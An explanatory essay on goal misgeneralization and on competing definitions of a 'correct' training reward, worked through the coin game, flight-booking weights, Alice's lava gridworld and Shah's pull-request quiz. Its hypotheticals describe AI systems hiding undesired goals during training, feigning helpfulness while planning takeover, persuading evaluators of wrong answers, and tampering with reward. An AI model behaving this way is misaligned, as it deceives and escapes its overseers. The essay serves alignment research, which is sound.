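# Can an AI learn the wrong goal when its training reward is correct?

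## What is goal misgeneralization, and why is it said to survive a correct reward?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. An earlier version of the paper used the term "objective robustness failure", which the researchers replaced with a term proposed by Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Shah's group published a second paper on the subject the same year, and *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022)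 presented that paper's results to a general audience.

Both groups think goal misgeneralization can occur even when the training reward was correct. Other researchers reject this, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how training works.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The *state* is the current situation, which in a grid maze is the square the agent occupies and the square that holds the goal. The *actions* are the moves open to the agent, here up, down, left and right. The *reward function* gives a numerical score to what the agent does, for instance 1 for reaching the goal square and 0 for everything else. The *policy* is the learned rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions which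 led to high scores become more likely.

One run through the maze produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. In the usual formulation, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) follows, later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal on its third step gets a return of 0.81, and one that needs ten steps gets about 0.39, so shorter paths give higher returns. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest average return.

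That average runs over the *training distribution*, the situations met in training and how often each occurs. *Deployment* is the use of the trained system afterwards, possibly in situations that training did not contain. The line between training and deployment is not always sharp. In *More Examples of Goal Misgeneralization*, a companion post to their paper, the DeepMind researchers point out that even for a system that never stops learning, each action is a test and all earlier experience is the training.

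In the standard set-up, the agent does not see the reward function itself, only individual scores for the states it visits and the actions it takes there. If every training maze has its goal in the same square, none of those scores come from a maze with the goal somewhere else. The reward function may score such mazes correctly, but that does not affect what the agent learns.

### The definition and its neighbours

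Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent performs well in training but competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. A *proxy goal* is a goal other than the intended one that calls for much the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some other situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the resulting policies as behaving "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal". The "as if" matters because, in this literature, attributing a goal to an agent means describing its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the agent trained on the *intended objective* and the reward it appears to optimize the *behavioural objective*, and they note that the two can differ even if the network has not learned to plan or search internally.

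They also give a formal version. For any trajectory τ, one can ask how probable it would be if it came from an agent trying to maximize some reward function R, and how probable it would be if it came from a "device", a fixed rule d with no aim behind it. Summing over all candidate reward functions and all candidate devices, each with a prior weight η, gives two numbers:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

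A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over the trajectories it produces there. This means the agent does badly at the intended objective, but its behaviour looks more like pursuing a different goal than acting aimlessly.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on four types of path through a small grid maze. The first solved the original maze, with start and goal in their usual places. The second led competently to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. The third came from a policy that had memorized a sequence of moves and got stuck when its starting square changed. The fourth reached the goal from any start. The calculated probability that an agent produced the path was 0.07 for the memorized one and 0.9999 for each of the others. So the definition separates a wrong goal from a lack of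 skill, at least in a maze small enough to compute everything.

The definition is hard to use outside such mazes. The same researchers concede that a sensible prior over objectives is difficult to choose and that the calculations quickly become intractable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward. In their larger experiments, Langosco and colleagues use a more informal test, in which they name a plausible proxy goal and show that the agent's behaviour fits it.

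The memorizing policy is simply incompetent in new situations, which the literature calls a failure of *capability generalization*. An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but one that keeps them while pursuing the wrong goal can use them to bring about states that an incompetent system would never reach.

Reward misspecification is a different problem, in which the reward function itself scores unwanted behaviour highly. A system that exploits the flaw engages in *specification gaming*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite an experiment in which human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing evaluators that it was right, without making its answers more accurate. The feedback rewarded persuasive wrong answers, and the system learned to produce them. The report lists this kind of failure and goal misgeneralization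 as separate ways a system can come to act against its developers' intentions.

### The claim

Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can lead to failure "even if the reward function is perfectly specified". They distinguish it from specification gaming by how the system scores on the training reward. A system that games its specification behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly because it is pursuing something else.

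The misgeneralizing agent scored well during training, or training would have changed it. "Poorly" means that its behaviour in the new situations gets a low score under the same reward function. That function is straightforward to apply in the coin game, because it is a program that gives 10 points for touching the coin, wherever the coin is. Scoring new behaviour is less straightforward when the training scores came from people who judged particular outputs and were never asked about any others.

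Shah and colleagues make the same contrast between specification gaming, which exploits a poor choice of reward, and goal misgeneralization, which can occur "even when the AI system is trained with a correct specification". The technical paper behind their post describes the feedback the system received in training as underspecified rather than incorrect.

### How correct feedback can leave the goal open

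Underspecification means that several goals fit the training feedback equally well. In an appendix to the paper, Shah's group illustrates it with a system that books flights. A version with invented flights shows the full mechanism.

Suppose the system describes each flight by three features: its price in hundreds of dollars, its number of stops, and whether it leaves before 7 a.m. (1 if so, 0 if not). It learns a weight for each feature from the user's choices. It then scores each flight by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, and books the flight with the highest score.

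In training the user makes two choices. Flight A costs $400, is non-stop and leaves at a civilized hour; flight B costs $300 and has one stop. The user takes A. Flight C is non-stop but leaves at 6 a.m.; flight D costs the same, leaves later and has one stop. The user takes C. Writing the three weights as [p, s, e], for price, stops and early departure, the choices give two inequalities:

- A over B: 4p > 3p + s, which simplifies to p > s.
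- C over D: 3p + e > 3p + s, which simplifies to e > s.

All the system can conclude is that a stop is worse than paying $100 more and worse than an early start. The weights [−1, −5, −3] satisfy both conditions, since −1 and −3 are each greater than −5. They describe an ordinary traveller who dislikes paying, dislikes early mornings and hates stops. But the weights [1, −5, 2] satisfy them too, since 1 and 2 are also greater than −5. These describe someone who hates stops and likes both high prices and early mornings. Working out the scores confirms that the two sets of weights agree on the training choices and part on a new one:

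| Choice | Flight | Price ($100s) | Stops | Early | Score under [−1, −5, −3] | Score under [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | A (chosen) | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| | B | 3 | 1 | 0 | −8 | −2 |
| Training 2 | C (chosen) | 3 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 5 |
| | D | 3 | 1 | 0 | −8 | −2 |
| New | E | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| | F | 4 | 0 | 1 | −7 | 6 |

Flights E and F are both non-stop. Under the first set of weights, the system books E. Under the second, it books F, which costs $100 more and leaves earlier, before 7 a.m. It books F competently, in that it reads the features and does the sums correctly, and finds the flight that its learned weights rank highest.

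Both training choices reflected what the user really wanted. Repeating them a thousand times would add no information, because they would yield the same two inequalities. A single choice between E and F would have excluded the second set of weights. The choice between E and F is a *distinguishing situation*, one in which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse on the intended goal than the best available behaviour.

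Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. The weights [−2, −10, −6] also fit the training choices, but they are the first set doubled, so they always lead to the same choice of flight. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on inferring rewards from observed behaviour, where the same difficulty arises. Two reward functions may differ only in scale, or they may reward different behaviour in some situation the observer has not yet seen. Goal misgeneralization arises from the second kind of ambiguity, when the situations that would distinguish the two goals occur only after training.

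When the feedback does not decide between the goals, the choice depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on one of several solutions that fit the training data. Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. These conditions don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy, but they expect that it often will, because proxies tend to be easier to learn. A proxy may depend on simpler features, such as a direction instead of an object, or it may provide reward more often along the way.

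Sometimes chance determines which goal an agent learns. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of a task in which the agent must reach a yellow line, and evaluated them on over 10 million episodes. They traced the agents' behaviour to detecting the goal through one particular colour channel, a choice they call arbitrary. Retraining with exactly the same procedure but a different random seed, the number that fixes the random elements of a training run, could change which objects the agents preferred.

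Shah and colleagues extend the argument to a hypothetical future system far more capable than any of these. Training might produce a model that does what its designers intend, or one that has an undesired goal and is clever enough to know that its designers would penalize it for showing this. The two models behave identically in training, so a specification that rewards only intended behaviour gives them the same scores. The problem is the same as in the flight example, but the stakes are much higher. This case is a thought experiment, so we can't infer from it how likely training is to produce the deceptive model.

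### The answers on offer

According to the 2022 papers, an AI can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The scores were right, but the system learned something else from them, so it makes sense to distinguish this from cases in which the scores were wrong.

Another answer is no, because the fault lies in the specification. John Wentworth (2020), in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argues that if training fully optimizes its objective and the result still fails in deployment, then the objective was a bad stand-in for what the designers wanted. On this view the objective includes the training environment, so a game in which the coin never moves is a badly specified task, even if its rule about coins is sensible. Critics replied in the comments that training never matches deployment exactly, so this definition would count practically every deployment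 failure as a specification failure. A separate argument for "no" applies when rewards consist of human judgements. If nobody ever scored a situation, it is doubtful that there was a correct score for it.

The answer also depends on what "correct" means. The user in the flight example gave correct feedback on every choice that came up, but that feedback didn't determine a correct ranking of E and F. Calling a reward correct may mean only that the scores it gave were correct, or that it would give correct scores in any situation. The difference matters in a case the DeepMind researchers discuss in *More Examples of Goal Misgeneralization*, where a language model gave detailed answers to harmful requests. They conclude that whether this was goal misgeneralization or specification gaming depends on how the human labellers would have reacted if the model had politely declined.

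## What can it mean to call a training reward correct?

A reward is correct if it matches what its designers want. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, lists three objectives that this comparison can involve. The list comes from a 2018 post by Ortega and colleagues on DeepMind's safety research blog.

- The *ideal objective* ("wishes") is the hypothetical objective that describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind.
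- The *design objective* ("blueprint") is the one they use to build the system. In reinforcement learning it is the reward function.
- The *revealed objective* ("behaviour") is the one that best describes what the system does.

Reward misspecification, which many researchers call *outer misalignment*, is a gap between the ideal and design objectives. Goal misgeneralization, or *inner misalignment*, is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. The revealed objective can change with the environment. In training, "reach the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" both described what the coin agent did. After the researchers moved the coin, only "run to the right-hand end" still described its behavior.

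Saying that an agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward therefore means that the ideal and design objectives match but the revealed objective differs. Whether the ideal and design objectives match depends on which situations the comparison covers. For example, two reward functions can give the same reward on every square of a training maze but different rewards on a kind of square that the maze lacks. Researchers have compared the two objectives in at least five ways, and a reward that is correct by one comparison may be incorrect by another.

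### The lava gridworld

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where the tests give different results. Alice, an engineer, wants her robot Rob to drive to a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects Rob to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognize those and builds a reward function on top of it. In deployment, Rob encounters lava. The perception system has never processed lava, so it returns a meaningless classification. The reward function turns this into an arbitrary score, and Rob may drive straight into the lava.

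The researchers built a simple version as a gridworld, a map of squares on which the robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

The scores in this example are invented. Each run lasts ten steps, and the reward function scores each step by the square where it ends. Alice wants 2 points for a step on the target, −1 for dirt, −5 for grass and −100 for lava. Her function scores target, dirt and grass correctly, but she forgets to list lava, and unlisted terrain scores 0. A robot that reaches the target stays there and keeps collecting 2 points a step.

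| Map | Route | Steps on each terrain | Total under the written reward | Total under the wanted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Around the lawn | 5 dirt, 5 target | 5 | 5 |
| Training | Across the lawn | 1 dirt, 2 grass, 7 target | 3 | 3 |
| Deployment | Around the lava | 6 dirt, 4 target | 2 | 2 |
| Deployment | Across the lava | 1 dirt, 2 lava, 7 target | 13 | −187 |

In the paper, Rob plans by scoring the possible routes with the written reward function and taking the highest-scoring one. On the training map it goes around the lawn, as Alice wants, but on the deployment map it crosses the lava.

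### Correct on the training data

In the narrowest sense, a reward is *correct on the training data* if every score given during training was the one the designers wanted. Alice's reward meets this standard because no training map contains lava and her function scores everything else correctly.

This reading best fits the DeepMind paper, where a scoring function evaluates the system on the training dataset, the inputs that the training algorithm uses to compute its updates. Rohin Shah has since described the same test as a way to sort failures. It first checks whether the feedback on the actual training data was bad. If the feedback was good, the fault lies in how the system generalized. Shah did not find this sorting very useful, since many real failures involve both bad feedback and bad generalization. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, applies a similar test.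 Byrnes counts a failure as outer misalignment only if, at some particular moment in training, the system acted against the programmer's intention and was rewarded for it.

Real training data usually contains some wrong scores, and under this definition a single one makes a reward incorrect. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2022) offers a version that comes in degrees, based on how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The rewards were at fault if correcting a few data points would have prevented it, but not if the system's inductive biases pushed so strongly towards the misbehaviour that even large changes would hardly have helped. In Alice's case, there are no wrong scores to correct.

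### Correct on every state

A reward function is *correct on every state* if it would give the score its designer wants in any possible situation, whether or not that situation comes up in training. Alice's function does not meet this definition because it gives lava a score of 0, and she wants −100.

Ngo's first way of defining the two failures uses this test. It takes a system that behaves competently but undesirably in a new environment and scores that behaviour with the original reward function. A high score means the reward was misspecified, and a low score means the goal misgeneralized. The lava route gets 13 points, far more than the safe route, so Alice's reward counts as misspecified, which is also what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it. Someone who looks only at the scores given in training would find nothing wrong with them and would have to attribute the same accident to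 generalization.

It is unclear which situations "every state" should include. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* considers a question-answering system that kidnaps people to do better at its task. If the system is narrow, it seems odd to blame the reward function for omitting a rule against kidnapping, because we feel the system should learn that in training. If it is a general intelligence, its objective clearly should cover kidnapping. The post proposes deciding in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. Ngo concedes that when the new environment is very different, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward function to it. Researchers disagree about whether a situation that nobody scored has a correct score.

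### Correct at the optimum

Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the terms outer and inner alignment, proposed judging a reward by the policies that maximize it rather than by individual scores. A reward is *correct at the optimum* if the designers would accept every policy that is optimal under it, given perfect training and unlimited data. Alice's reward fails this test too, because a robot that maximizes it on a map with lava takes the lava route.

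This verdict depends on Hubinger's meaning of "unlimited data", which covers everything the system will encounter, in deployment as well as in training. If the phrase meant unlimited data from lava-free maps, Alice's reward would pass. One critic, using this same gridworld, pointed out that a reward that gave 100 points for driving into lava would pass too.

John Wentworth replied that this still doesn't fix a single optimum. Suppose a system predicts from MRI scans whether patients have cancer, and some scans are ambiguous. The best guess for those scans depends on how often patients with such images have cancer. If 30% of them do in the training hospital and 70% do in the hospital that uses the system, the best guess is "no cancer" in the first and "cancer" in the second. Even with unlimited data pooled from both hospitals, the best guess depends on how much of the data comes from each.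 For reinforcement learning, Hubinger answers by asking for the policy that is optimal in the environment the system actually meets. Hubinger also accepts that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept starts to break down in such cases.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as "davidad", takes the idea further by scoring whole policies. The scoring function covers everything a policy would do, including in rare situations that training might never sample. It therefore has to contain a formal model of the world, and in Alice's case leaving lava out of that model would itself be a flaw in the specification. Dalrymple also asks that *nearly* optimal policies be acceptable, because real training seldom finds the exact optimum. Suppose Alice had given lava −6. On the deployment map above, the lava route would then total 1 and the safe route 2. The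 best policy would avoid the lava, but a policy that drove through it would score only one point less.

### Correct as a training setup

Wentworth treats the training environment as part of what the designers specify. By this standard, a reward and its environment together are *correct as a training setup* if every policy that does well in training also does well in deployment. Alice's setup fails because the policy "take the quickest route that stays off the grass" does as well as any other on her training maps but leads into the lava in deployment.

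Giving lava the right score doesn't fix the setup. Suppose Alice remembers the lava and sets its score to −100, but leaves her training maps, which contain no lava, unchanged. A robot that plans using the reward function can now avoid lava, provided its sensors can recognize it. But a robot that learns only from the scores it receives in training never receives the one for lava, so it can learn the same policy as before and drive into lava, even though the written reward is now correct in every state. Langosco and colleagues mean this kind of case when they describe goal misgeneralization under a perfectly specified reward. Wentworth would still call the setup incorrect.

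### Correct about reasons

All of these tests judge a system by what it does. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume a scoring function that depends only on outputs, but they suggest that interpretability techniques, which examine a network's internal computation, could let designers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. That gives a stricter standard, under which feedback is *correct about reasons* if it rewards a good output only when the system chose it for a good reason.

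The same paper has a hypothetical case that shows the difference. A company trains a system to write changes to its software. Programmers compare the proposals, merge the good ones, and use their judgements to train the system. The system's goal is to get people to click the "merge" button, and it writes useful changes because that is the best way to do so in training. If the programmers never approve a useless change, their feedback is correct on the training data. Under the stricter standard, the same feedback is incorrect from the start, because it rewards good work done for the wrong reason.

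Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on outward behaviour "behaviourist", and notes that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning does not allow for any other kind. Designers who could score internal computation would have more ways to get the reward wrong. Ngo accepts that more failures will count as failures of the reward as methods for scoring a network's internal activity improve, and sees this as progress because such failures are easier to understand and fix. Shah and colleagues warn that training on internal activity may instead produce a model that can also deceive the interpretability tools.

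### The written reward as evidence

Besides diagnosing Alice's mistake, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with a particular training environment in mind. Their central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it produces *in the training environment* is closer to what the designer really wants. They call the problem of inferring the wanted reward from the written one *inverse reward design*.

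In symbols, let w̃ be the written reward and w a candidate for the wanted one, each a list of scores for the different terrains. Let φ̃ be the average number of steps on each terrain when a robot follows w̃ in the training environment, so that w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour under the candidate. Then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the probability of the candidate before anyone has seen the written reward, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. It keeps a candidate from looking probable merely because it gives high scores to everything.

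In Alice's case φ̃ is 5 steps on dirt, 5 on the target, and none on grass or lava. If a candidate reward agrees with hers on the other terrains and gives lava a score ℓ, the value of the training behaviour is 5 × (−1) + 5 × 2 + 0 × ℓ = 5 for any ℓ. Z does not depend on ℓ either, because no reward Alice could have written would send a robot over lava on a map that has none. So the 0 she wrote for lava gives no information about ℓ, and a score of −100 or +50 is as probable as it was before.

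Grass is different, because the reward Alice wrote is evidence that she wants Rob off it. If she had secretly liked grass, at 5 points a step, the route across the lawn would have been worth 23 to her and the route around it only 5, and she would probably have written a reward that sent Rob across.

The robot then needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Averaging over the candidates would discard the uncertainty, since planning with an average reward is the same as planning with one fixed reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of candidates and chose the route with the best worst-case score. If the sample gives lava 0, −100 and +50, the lava route totals 13, −187 and 113. Its worst case is −187, while the safe route gets 2 under all three, so the robot goes around the lava. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes taking the worst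 case either for a whole route or for each state separately. In the original experiments, taking it for each state was substantially more robust. The researchers' explanation is that a whole-route worst case requires a single sampled candidate to capture the worst case for every terrain at once.

In their experiments, robots that planned this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings per square whose distribution depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava when the written reward was a direct function of those readings. All the methods did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier had a fair chance of labeling some lava square as the target.

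The method's inventors acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst avoids whatever its designer did not foresee, including good things like a giant pot of gold. The method also depends on the set of candidate rewards containing something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), another follow-up, notes that this set can differ from the set of rewards the designer is able to write, so the wanted reward may depend on features that the written one leaves out.

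Inverse reward design sets a weaker standard for a written reward than the other tests. The reward only has to be roughly correct at the optimum *within the training environment*, and Alice's reward is. By this standard, the mistake would be the robot's, for applying her reward function to lava as if she had meant it to apply there.

### Which kinds of correctness imply which

Some variations on the gridworld show how the first four tests differ. In those where lava is common in training, we assume the maps are varied enough that a robot can do well only by avoiding the lava.

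| Case | Correct on the training data | Correct on every state | Correct at the optimum | Correct as a training setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava scored 0, absent from training, present in deployment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lava scored −100, absent from training, present in deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lava scored −100, common in training and in deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As in the row above, with 5 points added to every score | No | No | Yes | Yes |
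| Lava scored 0, absent from training and from deployment | Yes | No | Depends on the range | Yes |

A reward that is correct on every state is also correct on the training data, since the training situations are among the possible ones. It is also correct at the optimum if the designers' wishes take the form of scores that add up over a run and the designers care only about behaviour, because the best policies for the written reward are then the best policies for the wanted one. Correctness on the training data implies none of the other three, as shown by the case where lava is scored 0 and appears only in deployment.

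A reward can be correct at the optimum and wrong on many states. Adding 5 points to every score makes each one different from what Alice wanted, but every ten-step run gains the same 50 points, so the ranking of routes does not change. Even if the test for every state ignored constant differences, a reward could fail it and still be correct at the optimum. If Alice gave lava −90 instead of −100, any run that touched lava would total at most −90 + 9 × 2 = −72, and any run that avoided it would total at least −50. The robot would never choose lava over a lava-free route, so it would make the same choices as under the reward she wanted.

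Adding a constant to a reward is harmless only for an agent that maximizes its expected score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it can affect a worst-case planner. Such a planner compares scores across several candidate rewards, so a constant added to one candidate can change which case is the worst. They concluded that the candidates need a common reference point, and in their tests, using the average behaviour in the training environment as that point worked best.

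A reward can be correct in any of the other senses without being correct as a training setup. When lava is scored −100 but never appears in training, the reward is right on every state, yet the robot can still learn to ignore lava. A correct setup also doesn't require a reward that is right everywhere. If Rob only ever works in gardens without lava, Alice's setup is fine even though her original function is wrong about lava. That function is correct at the optimum if we consider only those gardens, but not if we also consider a map with lava.

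Designers sometimes deliberately write a reward that differs from their true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues showing that this can be the best choice when an agent has limited abilities. Such a reward fails the test that every state must get the score the designers want, but it may still produce the behaviour they want.

Correctness about a system's reasons is independent of the other kinds of correctness and can conflict with them. When a system gives a good answer for a bad reason, no score can satisfy both a designer who judges outputs and one who judges reasons, because only the first should reward the answer. Scoring reasons also doesn't determine what the system will do in cases it hasn't seen. A robot may take the dirt path for good reasons, because it's quick and spares the lawn, but we can't tell from those reasons what the robot will do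 when it meets lava.

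## Is there a fact about how the reward would have scored situations training never contained?

A reward function can be correct on every state only if it assigns a score to every state, including those the agent never visited. Training samples only some of these scores, and they don't determine the rest. An idealized version of the coin game shows how much this matters.

### Two rewards, one network

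The level is a corridor of five squares with a wall at the right-hand end, and the agent starts on square 1. In every training level a coin lies on square 5, next to the wall, so the agent touches the coin and the wall at the same moment and the run ends. One designer writes a reward function that gives 10 points for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. Another writes one that gives 10 points for touching the wall and 0 for everything else. Each designer trains a neural network with the same algorithm, levels and random seed.

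The algorithm learns from *transitions*. A transition records a state s, the action a that the agent took there, the reward r that followed, and the next state s′. As Shah and colleagues note, in many reinforcement learning algorithms the training dataset consists of these records. After each batch of transitions Dₖ, the algorithm changes the network's weights θₖ by a rule of the form

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α g(θₖ, Dₖ)

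where α is the step size and g is the direction of change that the algorithm computes from the batch. The two training runs cannot come apart:

1. The seed fixes the starting weights, so both designers begin with the same θ₀.
2. With the same weights, seed and levels, the two agents take the same actions and visit the same states. The coin reward and the wall reward agree on every one of these transitions, giving 0 for a step that ends short of square 5 and 10 for the step that reaches it. The two batches are therefore identical, scores included.
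3. The same weights and the same batch give the same update, so both designers have the same θ₁.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later update.

The two designers end up with identical networks. With different seeds, their networks would probably have differed, but each possible network would have been as likely for one designer as for the other. The argument depends on the reward function affecting the network only through the sampled scores. A designer who also tested the network on levels with the coin elsewhere, and discarded versions that missed it, would be adding feedback.

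Now someone puts the coin on a ledge above square 3, and the network runs along the ground to the wall. Ngo's first definition of the two failures classifies competent but undesirable behaviour by its score under the original reward function. A high score means the reward was misspecified, and a low score means the goal misgeneralized.

| What the designer wants | Reward the designer wrote | Score for running past the coin to the wall | Classification |
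|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Coin | 0 | Goal misgeneralization |
| The coin | Wall | 10 | Reward misspecification |
| The wall | Wall | 10 | Desired behaviour |
| The wall | Coin | 0 | Desired behaviour |

The same network, behaving in the same way, falls under three different headings. The last row is not a failure because Ngo counts low-scoring behaviour as misalignment only if it is also undesirable. Researchers might learn from the network's weights that it heads for walls, but they could not learn which of the two reward functions had trained it.

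Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general result. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training distribution. The goals need not give the same scores, so the definition covers many more cases than the corridor. Their lemma is about a training method that may return any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and a goal that diverges badly from it elsewhere, the method may return an agent that pursues that goal in new situations.

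The lemma shows only that this can happen, because it deliberately leaves out the inductive biases that would make some agents more likely than others. It also assumes that there is always a fact about how the training objective would score a new situation, because the formal model defines that objective over every situation. In practice, someone has to explain where those scores come from.

### The pull-request quiz

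Rohin Shah found that specialists contradict themselves on this question. He gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers descriptions of two failures by an AI that writes *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that other programmers review and then merge or reject. He asked whether each failure was outer misalignment (reward misspecification), inner misalignment (goal misgeneralization) or ambiguous.

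In the shorter story, programmers check whether each pull request is useful, and throughout training they judge correctly. If it is useful, they merge it and the AI gets a reward. After deployment, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend their days merging pull requests that add useless print statements (lines of code that display text).

In the longer story, the training and correct feedback are the same, but the AI has noticed it is in training. It writes useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

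A majority called the shorter story reward misspecification, and almost everyone called the longer one goal misgeneralization. But the longer story only adds information to the shorter one. If the longer story is clearly goal misgeneralization, the shorter one must be either goal misgeneralization too or ambiguous.

Shah considered several explanations. People may answer "outer" when a story focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on the model's thinking, or they may reserve "inner" for deliberate deception. One commenter defended the pair of answers on the grounds that the shorter story is ambiguous but much more likely to describe a fault in the reward. Shah doubted that this explained the results. The quiz was small and informal, and participants changed their minds fairly quickly after discussing it, so it is better evidence that the categories are hard to apply consistently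 than that researchers hold any particular view.

Shah argues that the stories leave the design objective unspecified. It could have been how well a pull request implements the feature, as judged by a human programmer, in which case useless print statements score badly and the AI's goal misgeneralized. Or it could have been the probability that a programmer clicks "merge", in which case the farms score very well and the reward was misspecified. In training, the programmers merged exactly the useful pull requests, so the two objectives always agreed, like the coin and the wall. To choose between them, we have to say what reward the AI *would have* got in a situation that never occurred, and Shah points out that this means choosing a particular counterfactual.

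Other researchers chose differently. Steven Byrnes called both stories goal misgeneralization because the AI was never rewarded in training for behaviour the programmers did not want. A commenter who adopted David Dalrymple's idea of a function that scores whole policies found both stories ambiguous. The function could be the judgement that programmers reach under normal circumstances, in which case training failed to sample it widely enough. It could also be whatever physical process led people to click the button, in which case the fault lies mainly with the specification. The commenter preferred the second reading.

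### Rewards written as code

Another reply to Shah was that we often know what reward we would have given, because we can run the reward function, query the reward model, or ask the human labellers. How well this works depends on which of these supplied the reward.

The case for such a fact is strongest when the reward is computed by code. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, gets +1 for delivering checkmate, −1 for suffering it and 0 for a draw. A chess position that no training game reached is still either checkmate or not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, relies on this kind of fact when it describes the coin game as correctly specified, meaning that the agent gets a reward "if and only if it collects the coin". The training data from the idealized corridor would fit "if and only if it reaches the wall" equally well. The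 text of the program makes the coin the right answer, and Shah agrees that in such simple cases the counterfactual is clear enough for everyone to accept.

Reward code can return a definite value in a new situation without that value reflecting anything the designers had in mind. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem. They call this goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". A program that rewards touching any line and one that rewards touching anything yellow would give the same rewards in every training maze. A third program, which rewards only yellow lines, would reward neither the gem nor the red line. A programmer might write any of the three without thinking about gems, and that choice would determine whether the agent's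 behavior counts as goal misgeneralization.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar accident with their robot. Two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain in training, and the designer's reward happened to rely on one of them. On the test map, one sensor read some squares as grass and the other read them as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally drove to those squares, while one that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted went to a target that both sensors identified.

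The second robot treats any two rewards that would have produced similar behaviour in training as equally likely to be what the designer meant. This is sensible when the designer picked a sensor more or less at random. It is less convincing for the coin, because a programmer who writes a test for touching a coin has presumably thought about coins, and the method doesn't take that into account.

A reward program also assigns values only in the kind of environment it was written for. Ngo thinks it makes sense to apply the original reward function when the two environments are fairly similar, as when a Go program trained against an AI plays a human. It is much less clear what to do when a system moves from a simulation to the real world, or from one task to another. The code for the coin game checks whether two figures on a screen overlap. If the agent's software later controls a robot in a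 warehouse, that check has no input, and somebody would have to write a new one. The new check could treat metal discs, anything worth money, or whatever the customer ordered as coins, and nothing in the old program determines which to choose.

An agent might also interfere with the computer that calculates its reward, and so receive a high number for behaviour that the untampered function would score low. In such cases, "the original reward" could mean the program as written or the number the machine reports, so Ngo puts them in a separate category from misspecification and misgeneralization.

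### Learned reward models

For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a program. Developers of language models often collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict those preferences, and use its output as the reward. Once its weights are fixed, the reward model returns a number for any text, including text unlike anything the labellers saw. In that sense a learned reward has a definite value everywhere, just as a programmed reward does.

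However, the number depends heavily on chance. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but whose scores diverged on other data. They disagreed more when they came from pretraining runs with different random seeds, and a policy trained against one of them became highly tuned to that model's scoring.

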